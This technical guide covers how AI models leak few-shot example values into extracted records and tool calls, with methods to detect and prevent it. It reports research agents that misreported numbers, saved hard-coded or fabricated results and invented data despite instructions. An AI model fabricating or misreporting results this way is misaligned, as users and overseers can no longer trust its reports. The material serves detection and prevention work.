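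Some of the errors were easy to understand because a real value had been given the wrong label, like the delivery date that ended up as the due date on the Harbour Paper invoice. One paper gave its new method a fidelity of 0.9992, which was actually the value for the baseline it was meant to improve on. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error, and others presented the result of a single run as the average of several.

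### How the tracing method works

A simple search of the files misses most such errors. In the labeled samples, it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number:

1. It extracts a number from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the row, column and caption of its table.
2. It finds every saved value that rounds to that number, ignoring bulk data such as very long lists.
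3. It scores how well the label of each saved value matches the text in the paper.
4. It repeats the process with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the original number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every decoy.

If C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E is the set in the saved value's label, the score is

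s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the paper's text has 16 such words, the label has six, and they share three. Together they contain 19 different words, so the score is 3 / (√19 × √16), or about 0.17. That is high enough to pass if no decoy does as well.

One paper gave 0.8749 as the entropy of half a chain of particles. The checker certified this number because it matched a saved value of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Human reviewers agreed with both decisions.

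Of the 211 numbers that were not settings or extraction errors, the checker certified 85, and 78 of those were correct. But 80 of the other 126 were also correct, so a failure to certify is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of fabrication. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else.

### What the tracing leaves uncertain

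The 81% may overstate how often agents misreported real numbers. When the researchers searched the files for deliberately wrong numbers, 88% of them matched something. An invented number would therefore often match an unrelated value by chance, and reviewers could classify it as a real number that the agent had misreported. This plausibly explains one paper's multiplier of 1.57, whose only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. It is a much less plausible explanation for the fidelity of 0.9992, because the matching value in the file was also a fidelity, from a closely related experiment.

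Numbers that passed the test could also be false. The checker and the reviewers looked for a saved result, but a script can save a hard-coded number as easily as a calculated one. The fabricated files in the physics tasks would have counted as support for a paper that quoted them. The 1% failure rate for hard-coded values suggests hard-coding was rare here, but that rate depends on an automated judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 assess 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many on integrity as the official judge had.

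Even the six missing numbers were not clearly invented. Some were quoted from earlier research, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and not saved them. The files alone aren't enough to determine their origin.

The study also can't measure example leakage, because it searched only the agents' result files, not the instructions and original scientific paper in each agent's prompt. If an agent had copied a number from a sample table in the prompt, the search would have counted that number as missing, or as belonging to something else if it happened to match another saved value.

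## How to detect example data in an output

A copied value usually looks normal, so a program has to find it by comparing it with the example, the source document, or what the model returns after the example changes. In the Harbour Paper record, the due date of 2025-01-31 came from the Acme record in the prompt, and the real invoice gave no due date.

### Matching against the example

The cheapest check needs only the prompt and the output:

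1. List every value in the prompt's examples, including those in tool descriptions and standing instructions.
2. Convert the listed values and the output to common formats, so that "31 January 2025" and "2025-01-31" count as the same date.
3. Compare each field of the output with the list and flag any match.

This flags only the due date in the Harbour Paper record. It would also flag 31 January on an invoice that really was due that day, and "USD" on every dollar invoice if the list included currency codes. A match on an unusual value, such as a long reference number, is much better evidence of copying.

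Exact matching misses copies with small changes. Fuzzy matching can catch them, for instance by counting how many characters differ. It works well for product descriptions but badly for dates and amounts. The delivery date, 2025-01-14, differs from Acme's due date in only two of ten characters, so a rule that flags anything at least 80% similar would flag it as a copy. Neither method reliably catches an example that the model has paraphrased or translated.

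### Checking against the source

A grounding check tests whether an output value occurs in the permitted source. LangExtract does this by recording where each extraction begins and ends in the source text. An extraction that the library can't find in the source, such as one copied from a few-shot example, gets no position (`char_interval = None`), and one line of Python removes all of these:

```python
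grounded = [e for e in result.extractions if e.char_interval]
```

The Harbour Paper invoice doesn't contain the copied date, so this line would drop the date and the program could save null. It would also drop the date recalled from a template and the one invented to fit the format. The check works the same way wherever a wrong value came from, so it is more useful than matching for protecting a database but less useful for finding the cause.

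Checking that each value appears in the source can also reject correct values. The invoice might write its issue date as "6 January 2025" while the record needs "2025-01-06". LangExtract's sample prompt therefore asks for the exact text, which ordinary code can convert afterward. The same problem affects derived values. If the invoice said "payment within 30 days", the correct due date would be 5 February 2025, which appears nowhere in the document. A developer could have the model extract the payment term and the issue date, check both against the source, and let code add the 30 days.

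A LangExtract extraction can carry attributes, which don't have to be quotations. The library's tutorial, for example, attaches an emotional state of "wonder" to the name "ROMEO". The position belongs to the extracted text, not its attributes. If a developer stored the due date as an attribute of the invoice number, a copied date would pass the position check because HP-7734 would have a valid position.

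The check can miss a copied example value if that value also occurs in the source, as one does in the tutorial. The tutorial's example is a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the text to process is "Lady Juliet gazed longingly at the stars, her heart aching for Romeo". If the model copied "ROMEO" from the example, a search that ignored capitalization would find the name in the real text and accept it. That copy would be harmless because Romeo is a correct answer. But if the Acme record's due date had been 14 January, a copy of it would match Harbour Paper's delivery date, and the check would accept a wrong due date.

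Looser matching makes example data more likely to pass as real. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, which documents a version for the Elixir programming language, says that if the software can't find the whole extraction, it looks for the longest match that starts with the extraction's first word, and then for a fuzzy match. "Juliet is the sun", another value from the tutorial's example, might therefore match the real text on the word "Juliet" alone. The Elixir version labels each match by type, so a developer can choose to accept only exact ones.

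Matching and grounding are more informative together:

| In the example? | In the source? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model copied the value, or arrived at the same one by chance |
| No | Yes | The value is real, though it may be in the wrong field |
| Yes | Yes | Either one could be the origin |
| No | No | The model derived, reworded, recalled or invented the value |

### Swap tests

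A swap test, in which the developer changes only the sample date and reruns the same invoices, can also measure how often the example leaks. For an example value v, the leak rate is

P(output contains v | v in the example) − P(output contains v | v replaced)

Suppose 100 invoices have no due date. When the sample record contains 2025-01-31, the model returns that date for 12 of them. When the sample record contains 2025-01-23 instead, the model still returns 2025-01-31 for 3. The leak rate is 12% − 3%, or 9 percentage points.

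The subtraction removes values that the model memorized in training, because it would output them whichever date the sample record contained. Suppose the model copies the sample date with probability L and otherwise produces v with probability g. The first term is then L + (1 − L)g and the second is (1 − L)g, so the difference is L. Good guesses and invoices that really have the date v cancel out in the same way.

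This works only if the replacement changes nothing else. Replacing the date with "xxx" would also remove the date format, which could change how the model fills the field. A realistic replacement also gives the developer a value to search for. If the model is copying, 2025-01-23 should now appear in roughly 9 of the 100 records, plus any that contain it for other reasons.

With 100 runs of each version, a result of 9 points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. With 1,000 runs of each and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 2 points. A negative leak rate would mean that the example made the model avoid the value, as Fairoze and colleagues observed with private numbers.

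### Tracing an output to parts of the prompt

A swap test requires the developer to suspect a particular example. Context attribution methods instead score every part of the prompt by how much it contributed to an output. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time and measures how the probability of the original output changes. Removing the Acme record should make 2025-01-31 much less likely, while removing Harbour Paper's address should make little difference. Removing a record also removes the format it demonstrates, so a swap test is still useful once the developer suspects a particular example.

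Leave-one-out is expensive because a prompt with 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 runs to score each token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed how to estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε with a number of model calls that grows as

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 calls, times a constant that the formula omits. The formula doesn't include the prompt's length. The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the combined effects of removing several tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method of the same general kind can work with substantially fewer calls. Their method requires access to the model's internal calculations, and they tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

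Removing one part of the prompt can also fail to reveal copying when the value appears twice. If both the sample record and a tool description contain 2025-01-31, the model can still copy the date from one after the other is deleted. *TokenShapley* (2025) addresses this kind of problem with a measure from game theory that considers a token's contribution across many subsets of the context. A model that reasons in writing may copy the sample date into its reasoning and from there into the record, so a method that looks only at the last step would attribute the date to the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence back through the model's own text to the prompt.

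None of these methods shows whether information came from the prompt or from the model's training when both contain it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with six supporting passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen. The researchers adapted four attribution methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method scored 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

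Three of the four methods also gave passages lower scores once the model had learned their content, because removing a passage changes little if the model can answer without it. A swap test has the same limit. If a model would return 2025-01-31 for almost every invoice without seeing it in the example, putting that date in the example can't make it much more common, so the leak rate will be close to zero.

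### Sentinel values

The solution is to test with values that the model would almost never produce by itself. A sentinel value is a rare, recognisable value that a developer puts in an example so that any copy will be obvious. A sentinel version of the Acme record might be:

```json
{"vendor": "Quorvex Lumbrin Ltd", "invoice_no": "QZ-840317",
 "total": "7,318.46 USD", "due_date": "2031-10-17"}
```

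Before the test, the developer checks that none of the real invoices contain these values. The second term of the leak rate is then close to zero, so the share of outputs that contain a sentinel is a good estimate of the leak rate. If the developer uses a different sentinel in each place, such as the sample record and a tool description, they can also tell where a leaked value came from.

An exact search for a sentinel misses altered copies, such as "QZ-840318" in place of "QZ-840317" or a reworded description. Unusual values may also leak less often than realistic ones. A model might not copy a 2031 due date onto a 2025 invoice but might copy one in January 2025, so a test that uses only the 2031 date could underestimate leakage. Swapping one ordinary date for another in the example gives a better estimate for that field.

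Finding no sentinels doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. You can estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 similar records would still contain about 100 copied values.

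The trials need to be independent and resemble the cases that matter. Running one invoice 300 times shows little about other invoices, and testing 300 invoices that all state a due date shows little about invoices that don't.

### A log of where each value came from

A value log saves the results of the checks along with the record, so that whoever finds a wrong date later can trace it:

```json
{"field": "due_date", "value": "2025-01-31",
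 "source_position": null,
 "example_match": "acme_record.due_date",
 "prompt_version": "invoice-v14"}
```

This entry shows that the date matches the sample record and does not appear on the invoice. The developer can use the prompt version to find other records from the same template.

A log should distinguish the sources that influenced an output from those that support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The sample Acme record influenced Harbour Paper's due date but is not evidence for it. A log that listed only what the model read would include both the sample record and the invoice, without showing which one could justify the date.

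For tool calls, *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a procedure for labeling the source of each argument:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered or a trusted constant, use that as its source.
2. Otherwise, look for an exact match in the results of earlier tool calls.
3. Otherwise, look for a known source that a reliable conversion could have turned into the value.
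4. If the source is still unclear, give the value low trust when the argument carries authority. For other arguments, ask a language model to classify it, and treat an uncertain answer cautiously.

Suppose a user asks about Harbour Paper and the agent copies the example value INV-1001 from a tool description. The value matches neither the request nor any earlier result, so it would reach the fourth step. But if the developer had registered everything in the tool descriptions as trusted constants, the value would pass at the first step, so example values need a separate label.

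An agent can also write the log itself. In *TRACER* (2026), the model names the tool call behind each sentence of its answer and gives the source text. A verifier then checks that the call happened, that its result contains the text, and that the text relates to the sentence in the way the model stated. This check is essential because a model that made up a value could also make up a source for it.

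### Checks for sample data in code

Code needs different checks because the sample data may appear only when something fails. The developer first lists the production paths and then searches them. Each search would catch some versions of the faulty invoice page and miss others:

| Search | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from test folders | An imported Acme fixture | The same records pasted into the page's code |
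| Values that appear in fixtures or specifications | "Acme Corp" written into the code | Invented invoices that match no fixture |
| Names such as "sample", "mock" or "fake" | `SAMPLE_INVOICES` | The same list renamed `DEFAULT_INVOICES` |
| Random-number generators | Randomly generated totals | Totals from a fixed formula |
| Error handlers that return data | A sample list returned after `except` | A fallback inside another service |

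Some of the results will be legitimate uses of random numbers, such as security codes and simulations. Checking only certain variables, as Kuznetsov and colleagues' checker does, reduces these false alarms. A check for the invoice page could flag random numbers only when they end up in an amount, a date or a supplier's name.

Running the program with a broken source tests its behavior directly. The following test makes every request to the billing service time out:

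```python
def test_billing_failure_is_visible(monkeypatch):
    def fail(*args, **kwargs):
        raise requests.Timeout()
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "get", fail)
    with pytest.raises(requests.Timeout):
        get_unpaid_invoices()
```

The test passes only if the function lets the error through. The version with the hidden fallback returns the Acme invoice instead, so it fails the test no matter what the sample list is called.

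A swap test also works for code. The developer has a test server return one set of invoices and then another with different names and totals. The page should change to match, but a hard-coded total will stay the same. If the values are random, an agent can't write a special case to pass the test. The swap test finds sample data that the program always shows, while the timeout test finds sample data that it shows only after a failure.

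### Why a schema check accepts a valid wrong value

Many systems check each tool call against a schema before running it. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, sorts tool-call errors into five classes, which show what such a check can do:

| Class | Error | Can a check of tool names and schemas catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The tool doesn't exist | Yes |
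| H2 | An argument is missing or not in the schema | Yes |
| H3 | A value has the wrong type or is out of range | Yes |
| H4 | The tool is real but not available at this step | No, this needs a check of permissions |
| H5 | The arguments belong to a different tool | Only if they break the named tool's schema |

A schema check uses only the call and the schema. If arguments meant for one tool also satisfy another tool's schema, the resulting call is identical to a valid one, and Iyer proves that no check of this kind can reject it. In a test of 400 scripted H5 calls, 61 passed, and all 61 were valid for the tool they named. The pass rate depends on how similar the tools are. It was only 1.5% on a more realistic set of tools with fewer field names in common.

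Iyer's proof is about arguments taken from another tool, but the same reasoning applies to arguments taken from an example. A payment lookup for INV-1001 is the same call whether the user asked about Acme Corp or Harbour Paper, and a schema doesn't contain the user's request.

### Language models as judges

A second language model can judge whether a tool call fits the request. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to find made-up arguments in a benchmark of 109 conversations. The judge received the conversation, the tool calls and the schemas, with instructions to reject any value that the conversation did not explicitly mention. Even a correct airport code counted as made up if nobody had stated it.

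The judge accepted 72.4% of the arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, and 36.3% of those from Claude 3 Haiku. It accepted only 83.1% of the arguments in the human-written reference answers, and the rest probably include many reasonable inferences that broke the strict rule. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the models, but they don't show how often each one made something up.

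*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven judges it tested accepted correct values less often when the text in front of them didn't state the value. In one benchmark, the tool's schema gave default values for arguments that the user hadn't mentioned. The judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, although they could read the defaults in the schema.

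In another test, the researchers moved the correct value into a long tool result, along with seven wrong ones. Four judges separated right from wrong values almost perfectly when the correct value came early enough to be included in their input. When their input cut off before the correct value, they did no better than chance and generally scored a wrong value that was in their input above the correct one.

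This suggests that a judge that can see the Acme record might accept 2025-01-31 because the date appears in that record. Ma, Wang and colleagues didn't test examples in prompts, but it is safer to give the judge the invoice without the sample record. In their remedy, a separate model reads the full history, but not the proposed value, and writes down what the value should be. The judge then compares the two values. This restored nearly perfect scores in the test with the hidden value. For invoices, the separate model would also have to work without the sample record, or it could copy the same date.

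A judge that raises too many false alarms can make an agent worse. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, had a critic check each of an agent's actions before the agent carried it out. If the critic objected, the agent had to reconsider. With GPT-4.1 as the critic, 46.8% of all the actions it judged were correct ones that it flagged, and only 24.0% were correct ones that it let through. It therefore objected to about two-thirds of the correct actions. The researchers also trained two small critics on past actions with explanations of why each was right or wrong:

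| Critic | Correct actions flagged | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 18% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The trained critics made the agent more consistent but did not raise its success rate on a single attempt. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a current model might do better without special training.

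Errors can also enter after a correct tool call, when the model writes its answer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 48,741 samples for detecting these errors. Some samples closely resemble the case of the missing due date. To make them, the researchers took a correct answer and deleted some of the fields it relied on from the tool's result. In one sample, the answer still gave the red value of a color as 184, but that value was no longer in the result. A detector has to mark the exact words that the tool's result doesn't support.

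The main measure was F1, which combines the share of marked text that was wrong with the share of wrong text that the detector marked. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi 2.6 averaged about 66 to 68 out of 100. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset scored about 79. Ivanov and colleagues write that adding examples sharply reduced the large models' scores, but their results table shows changes of two points or less, including a slight gain for GPT-4o.

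The trained model's advantage may be smaller on real errors, because the researchers created much of the dataset by editing correct answers, which can leave clues. In an early version, 99% of the samples in one error class ended with a "Would you like..." question, so a detector could have recognized the class from that question alone. The researchers removed that pattern and another in answer length. The dataset labels whether a tool's result supports a statement, not where an unsupported statement came from, so these scores don't measure how well a detector finds example leakage.

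### How many flags are real

Because leaks are rare, most flags can be false even when a detector seems accurate. Suppose that 0.5% of 10,000 records contain a leaked value. The detector catches 95% of these records and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Of the 50 records with a leak, it flags 47.5 on average.
- Of the 9,950 records without one, it flags 99.5.
- Of the 147 flags, 47.5 are real, or about 32%.

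The false positive rate has a much larger effect on this share than the recall, the proportion of leaks that the detector catches. Even perfect recall would raise the 32% only to 33%. Changing the false positive rate has these effects:

| False positive rate | False flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 47.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 47.5 | 32% |
| 17% | 1,691.5 | 47.5 | 3% |

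The last row uses the rate at which the judge in *CONFETTI* rejected the human-written arguments. A reviewer would have to read more than 1,700 records to find 47 or 48 leaks.

A second check on the flagged records can remove most of the false flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 45 of the real flags and one false one. In practice, two checks often make mistakes on the same records. For example, an invoice that was really due on 31 January 2025 could match the example date, and a simple search of the source could miss the date if it was written as "31/1/25". Rerunning the flagged invoices with a different sample date would be a better second check because it doesn't depend on how the date is written. It would also require rerunning only 147 of the 10,000 invoices.

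Reviewing flags doesn't show how many leaks the detector missed. In this example, the 9,853 unflagged records contain 2.5 leaks on average, so a reviewer who read 300 of them at random would have about a 7% chance of finding one. To measure recall, the developer can put known example values into copies of correct records and count how many the detector catches. These planted errors should include reworded descriptions and dates that also appear elsewhere in the invoice, or the test will cover only the errors that are easiest to find.

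## How to write and mark examples so they are not used as data

Checks find a copied value only after the model has returned it. Developers can also make copying less likely, and easier to notice, by changing how a prompt presents its examples. Most of the advice on this comes from the companies that sell the models, and little of it includes measurements.

### Rewriting the invoice prompt

Suppose that the original invoice prompt looked like this:

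```text
Extract the vendor, invoice number, total and due date as JSON.

{"vendor": "Acme Corp", "invoice_no": "INV-1001",
 "total": "1,250.00 USD", "due_date": "2025-01-31"}

{INVOICE_TEXT}
```

The program replaces `{INVOICE_TEXT}` with the text of each new invoice. Nothing in the prompt marks the Acme record as an example, so the model could take it for part of the input. The developer can fix this in six stages:

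1. Delimit and label the example. The developer puts the record between tags and adds the short invoice it came from. The tags show where the example begins and ends, and the sample invoice shows that every value in a record comes from a document.
2. State that the sample values are never answers. The rule "take every value from the invoice" tells the model what to do, which Anthropic recommends over telling it what to avoid. Anthropic also advises giving the reason for an instruction, which here is that the record goes into the company's accounts.
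3. Separate the example from the real input. The instructions and examples go in the developer's message and the real invoice goes in the user's message, under a different tag. If both invoices had the same tag, the text before the real record would match the text before the sample record more closely, and induction heads respond to such matches. The field names still have to repeat, so some of the match remains.
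4. Vary the values. If the only sample is in dollars, the model can't tell whether "USD" is part of the format. A second sample in pounds shows that the currency can change while the layout stays the same.
5. Add an example with a missing field. The second sample invoice has an issue date but no due date, and its record has null. This shows that null is a valid answer and that another date is not a substitute.
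6. Allow "not found" everywhere. The prompt, the output schema and the accounting software all have to accept null. If any of them requires a date, the model is under pressure to supply one.

The developer's message now reads:

```text
Extract the vendor, invoice number, total and due date from the text
in <invoice> and return them as JSON. The record goes into our accounts,
so take every value from <invoice>. The examples are fictional and show
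only the format. If <invoice> doesn't state a value, return null.
```

<examples>
<example id="1">
<sample_text>
Acme Corp. Invoice INV-1001. Total: US$1,250.00.
Payment due January 31, 2003.
</sample_text>
<sample_record>
{"vendor": "Acme Corp", "invoice_no": "INV-1001",
 "total": "1,250.00 USD", "due_date": "2003-01-31"}
</sample_record>
</example>
<example id="2">
<sample_text>
Osprey Catering. No. 55/018. Issued 2 August 2004. Total: £318.40.
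</sample_text>
<sample_record>
{"vendor": "Osprey Catering", "invoice_no": "55/018",
 "total": "318.40 GBP", "due_date": null}
</sample_record>
</example>
</examples>
```

The sample dates are now much older than any invoice the system will process, so a program can reject them if they appear in a real record.

However, a second example gives the model more values to copy, including null. A model that copies null will miss due dates that the invoice states, so the developer should test invoices with and without a due date. Null also means only that the model found no date in the text it received, and that text may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly cautions that missing evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no".

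The rule about where to take values from is probably not enough by itself, since research agents often invented data after developers told them not to. Other instructions can also conflict with it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers a prompt that instructs an agent to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and keep working. That may suit a coding task, but a developer who uses the prompt to extract records should add that the agent must never assume a value.

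### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommend

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend putting tags around examples. Anthropic puts each example in `<example>` tags, and several together in `<examples>` tags, so that Claude can distinguish them from instructions. In OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, each sample input is linked to its output by a shared id, such as "example-1". Google's *Include few-shot examples* recommends XML-like tags and the same format for every example. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide says these tags are likely to work less well when the documents contain a lot of XML, as some electronic invoices do.

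The companies also broadly agree on which examples to choose. OpenAI recommends a diverse range of inputs. Anthropic recommends varied examples that closely resemble the real task and cover edge cases, such as an invoice with no due date. Google warns that too many examples can make a model overfit, or follow them too closely, and that models may pick up unintended patterns from examples given without clear instructions.

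OpenAI and Anthropic differ on where to put examples. OpenAI usually puts them before the documents the model works from. For prompts with more than 20,000 tokens of documents or data, Anthropic advises putting that material above the instructions and examples. This places the sample record closer to the answer than the real document is. Neither company gives figures on whether the order affects copying, and most invoices are too short for Anthropic's advice to apply.

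OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide recommends putting sample tool calls in a separate section of the system prompt and keeping the tool's description short. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a dedicated field for sample inputs, each of which must be valid under the tool's schema. *Advanced tool use*, a copy of an Anthropic article, recommends one to five examples per tool with realistic data, including some that fill in only the minimum. A minimal example shows that optional parameters can stay empty. However, a copied value is harder to notice if it is realistic and valid.

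Along with its warning about sample phrases, OpenAI recommends telling the model to vary them. This works for greetings but not for data. If the model changes an example due date by a day, the date is still wrong, and an exact search for the original will no longer find it. A better solution is to use a placeholder, as in the stock phrase "Okay, here's what I found: [response]" from the sample prompt for the fictional phone company. This gives the model the wording and leaves it to supply the facts.

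OpenAI's more recent *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples, and keeping an example if it expresses a product requirement or fixes a measured problem. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional. They cover whole prompts, so they don't show the effect of removing examples alone, and they don't measure how often agents copy examples.

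### The "example_user" convention

OpenAI once suggested sending each example as a system message with its `name` field set to `example_user` or `example_assistant`. OpenAI wanted to make clear that these messages were not part of a real conversation and that the model shouldn't refer back to them. A user quotes this advice from the OpenAI Cookbook in the forum thread *The best way to refer to example conversation as knowledge source*.

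The evidence on whether this convention worked seems to be only anecdotal. The user who quoted the advice felt it worked less well than presenting the examples as ordinary conversation. In another thread, *How to encode examples into GPT3.5-Turbo prompts*, a user reported that the model could answer a question from an added system message only if the message had a `name` field, and took this as confirmation of OpenAI's advice. But the convention was meant to stop the model from using the content of such messages as information, and if the model was answering from that content, the name had not stopped it.

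The convention no longer appears to be OpenAI's standard advice. OpenAI now typically puts examples in tagged pairs inside a developer message, and its GPT-6.2 guide doesn't discuss few-shot examples or these names. A developer who maintains an older prompt with the names should test whether they prevent copying rather than assume they do. Microsoft describes a third option, writing the examples as ordinary chat messages, which risks the model treating them as real.

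### An experiment on hiding reference text

The largest measured effect comes from a different kind of task. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose research ideas from a set of related papers. To produce good training examples, they gave the model the papers and a reference text listing what a strong proposal should contain. They had derived this list from a real paper that built on the same work. They then planned to train the model on its own proposals with the reference text removed, so a proposal that mentioned the reference text would teach the model to cite something it would not have later.

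The researchers tested an unprotected prompt and six protections. For each, Qwen3-8B wrote 50 proposals, five on each of ten problems. A proposal counted as a leak if it quoted the reference text or referred to it directly, for example with "the rubric says". A language model also judged what share of the listed criteria the proposals met.

| How the prompt presented the reference text | Proposals with a leak | Criteria met |
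|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with no protection | 50 of 50 | 84% |
| As things the model already knew from its reading | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| As single keywords | 0 of 50 | 52% |
| As qualities that a good proposal should have | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| As a checklist for revising a finished draft | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| In stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | 2 of 50 | 96% |
| Only as weights showing which criteria mattered most | 1 of 50 | 70% |

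The two leaks counted in each of the checklist and staged versions were false alarms, because the model had used "criterion" in its ordinary sense. With only 50 proposals each, small differences between the protections mean little. Even if all 50 were independent, zero leaks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and these proposals covered only ten problems.

Using keywords stopped the leaks but also removed most of the useful detail. A keyword might name a topic without explaining which problem the proposal should solve or how. The unprotected prompt met 84% of the criteria and the keyword version only 52%, so a low leak rate can mean the model no longer has enough guidance to do the task.

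The first protection in the table seems to avoid this trade-off. It rewrote each criterion as an observation that the model had supposedly made from "your reading of the recent literature". The proposals stopped mentioning the reference text, but they met every criterion, so its content was still reaching them. Their wording was also closer to the ground-truth reference than that of the unprotected proposals. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to use the ideas without saying where they came from.

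The same protection would be harmful for invoices, because it would amount to telling the model that it already knows payment is due on 31 January. The model might never write "according to the example", but it would be more likely to return that date. A few-shot example belongs to a different input, and the model should take only its form, whereas the reference text in *IdeaAnchor* was written for the same problem the model was solving. The 100% leak rate is therefore not an estimate of how often few-shot prompts leak.

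Two of the other protections could be adapted for record extraction. Describing qualities would mean writing "give dates as year-month-day" instead of showing a date. Revising a finished draft would mean having the model extract the values first, with no example in the prompt, and formatting them in a second step. If ordinary code does the formatting, there is no sample value to copy in either step. Chen and colleagues did not test either protection on extraction.

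### Replacing familiar people with fictional ones

The test with fictional people in *Fidelity Before Structure* suggests that examples can be useful without their original content, although the keyword result might suggest otherwise. One of the original samples in the paper's extraction prompt described a woman named Melanie planning a camping trip in June 2023. The fictional replacements kept the same structure, types of fact and date formats.

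| Measure | Original examples | Fictional examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 699 questions | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Correct answers, 321 questions about time | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Lead over a standard retrieval system on questions about time | 14.7 points | 13.1 points |

The 14.7 and 13.1 points are the fact-extraction system's lead over a simpler system that searches the conversation. The best-performing system, which stores the conversation word for word, beat the extraction system with both sets of examples, by 15.9 and then 15.5 points overall.

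The drop on questions about time is about five questions. Across all the questions, 41 results changed in one direction and 38 in the other, a difference well within chance. Most of the examples' benefit therefore seems to have come from their form, as Min and colleagues found with random labels. The test shows that using fictional people in examples does little harm to the results, but it does not show that this prevents leaks. Fictional people do make a leak easier to find, because a search for their names should return nothing unless an example has leaked.

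The prompt also has sample values outside the labeled examples, where a developer could easily overlook them. Its definitions of the types of fact include short samples in brackets, such as "Budget is $50k". A model could copy these too, so a search for sample values has to cover the rules as well. The prompt handles missing information better. Its samples leave the time field empty for facts that have no date, and the instructions for a second pass show an empty list as the correct answer when there is nothing to add.

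### Choosing the sample values

Developers can use realistic values, abstract slots, reserved values or no example at all:

| Type of example | What it teaches | How it fails | How easily a leak is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic values, such as 2025-01-31 | Format, conventions and typical content | The model returns a plausible wrong value | With difficulty, because the value passes format checks |
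| Abstract slots, such as `{DUE_DATE}` | Field names and layout | The model has to guess the format, or returns the slot itself | Easily, because the slot is not a date |
| Reserved values, such as example.com | The format of an address or a phone number | Most business fields have no reserved values | Easily, if a program rejects them |
| No example | Nothing beyond the instructions and schema | The model may misunderstand a convention or invent a value | There is no example to leak, but inventions are still hard to see |

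Vendors tend to favor realistic examples. Google recommends them in its slides on prompts with images, and Anthropic recommends them in its article on tools. The experiment with fictional people suggests an example can be realistic in form without using values that could be true of a real customer.

Abstract slots work best when they also show the format. `YYYY-MM-DD` shows the order of year, month and day, while `{DUE_DATE}` doesn't. The curly brackets may also make a prompt template's program treat `{DUE_DATE}` as a variable and try to fill it in. If an example is only partly abstract, an agent can still copy its concrete fields as data. Chen and colleagues gave their judge a sample assessment with the comments "No mention of Y" and "Method addresses Z", which nobody would mistake for real comments. But the sample also had a total score of 2 out of 3, which would look like a real score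 if the judge copied it.

Reserved values are ones that no real person or company should have. Internet standards reserve example.com for documentation, and the phone numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 are reserved for fiction in North America. An email sent to an example.com address won't reach a customer by mistake, and a program can safely reject any customer record that contains a reserved value. But the rejected record doesn't show whether the value came from the prompt or from training memory.

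No standard reserves dates, totals or invoice numbers for use in examples. A company can reserve its own by using sample dates from before it was founded and setting aside invoice numbers it will never issue. These work much like sentinel values but can look more ordinary. If a model copies a date from 2003 less often than a current one, using the older date makes a test less likely to detect copying but also reduces copying in a working system.

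With no examples, the developer relies on instructions and a schema. In its GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI recommends taking the description of the output format out of the prompt and using Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the response follow a schema. For the invoice, the schema could describe the due date as follows:

```json
"due_date": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "Payment deadline stated on the invoice, as YYYY-MM-DD. Null if none is stated."
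}
```

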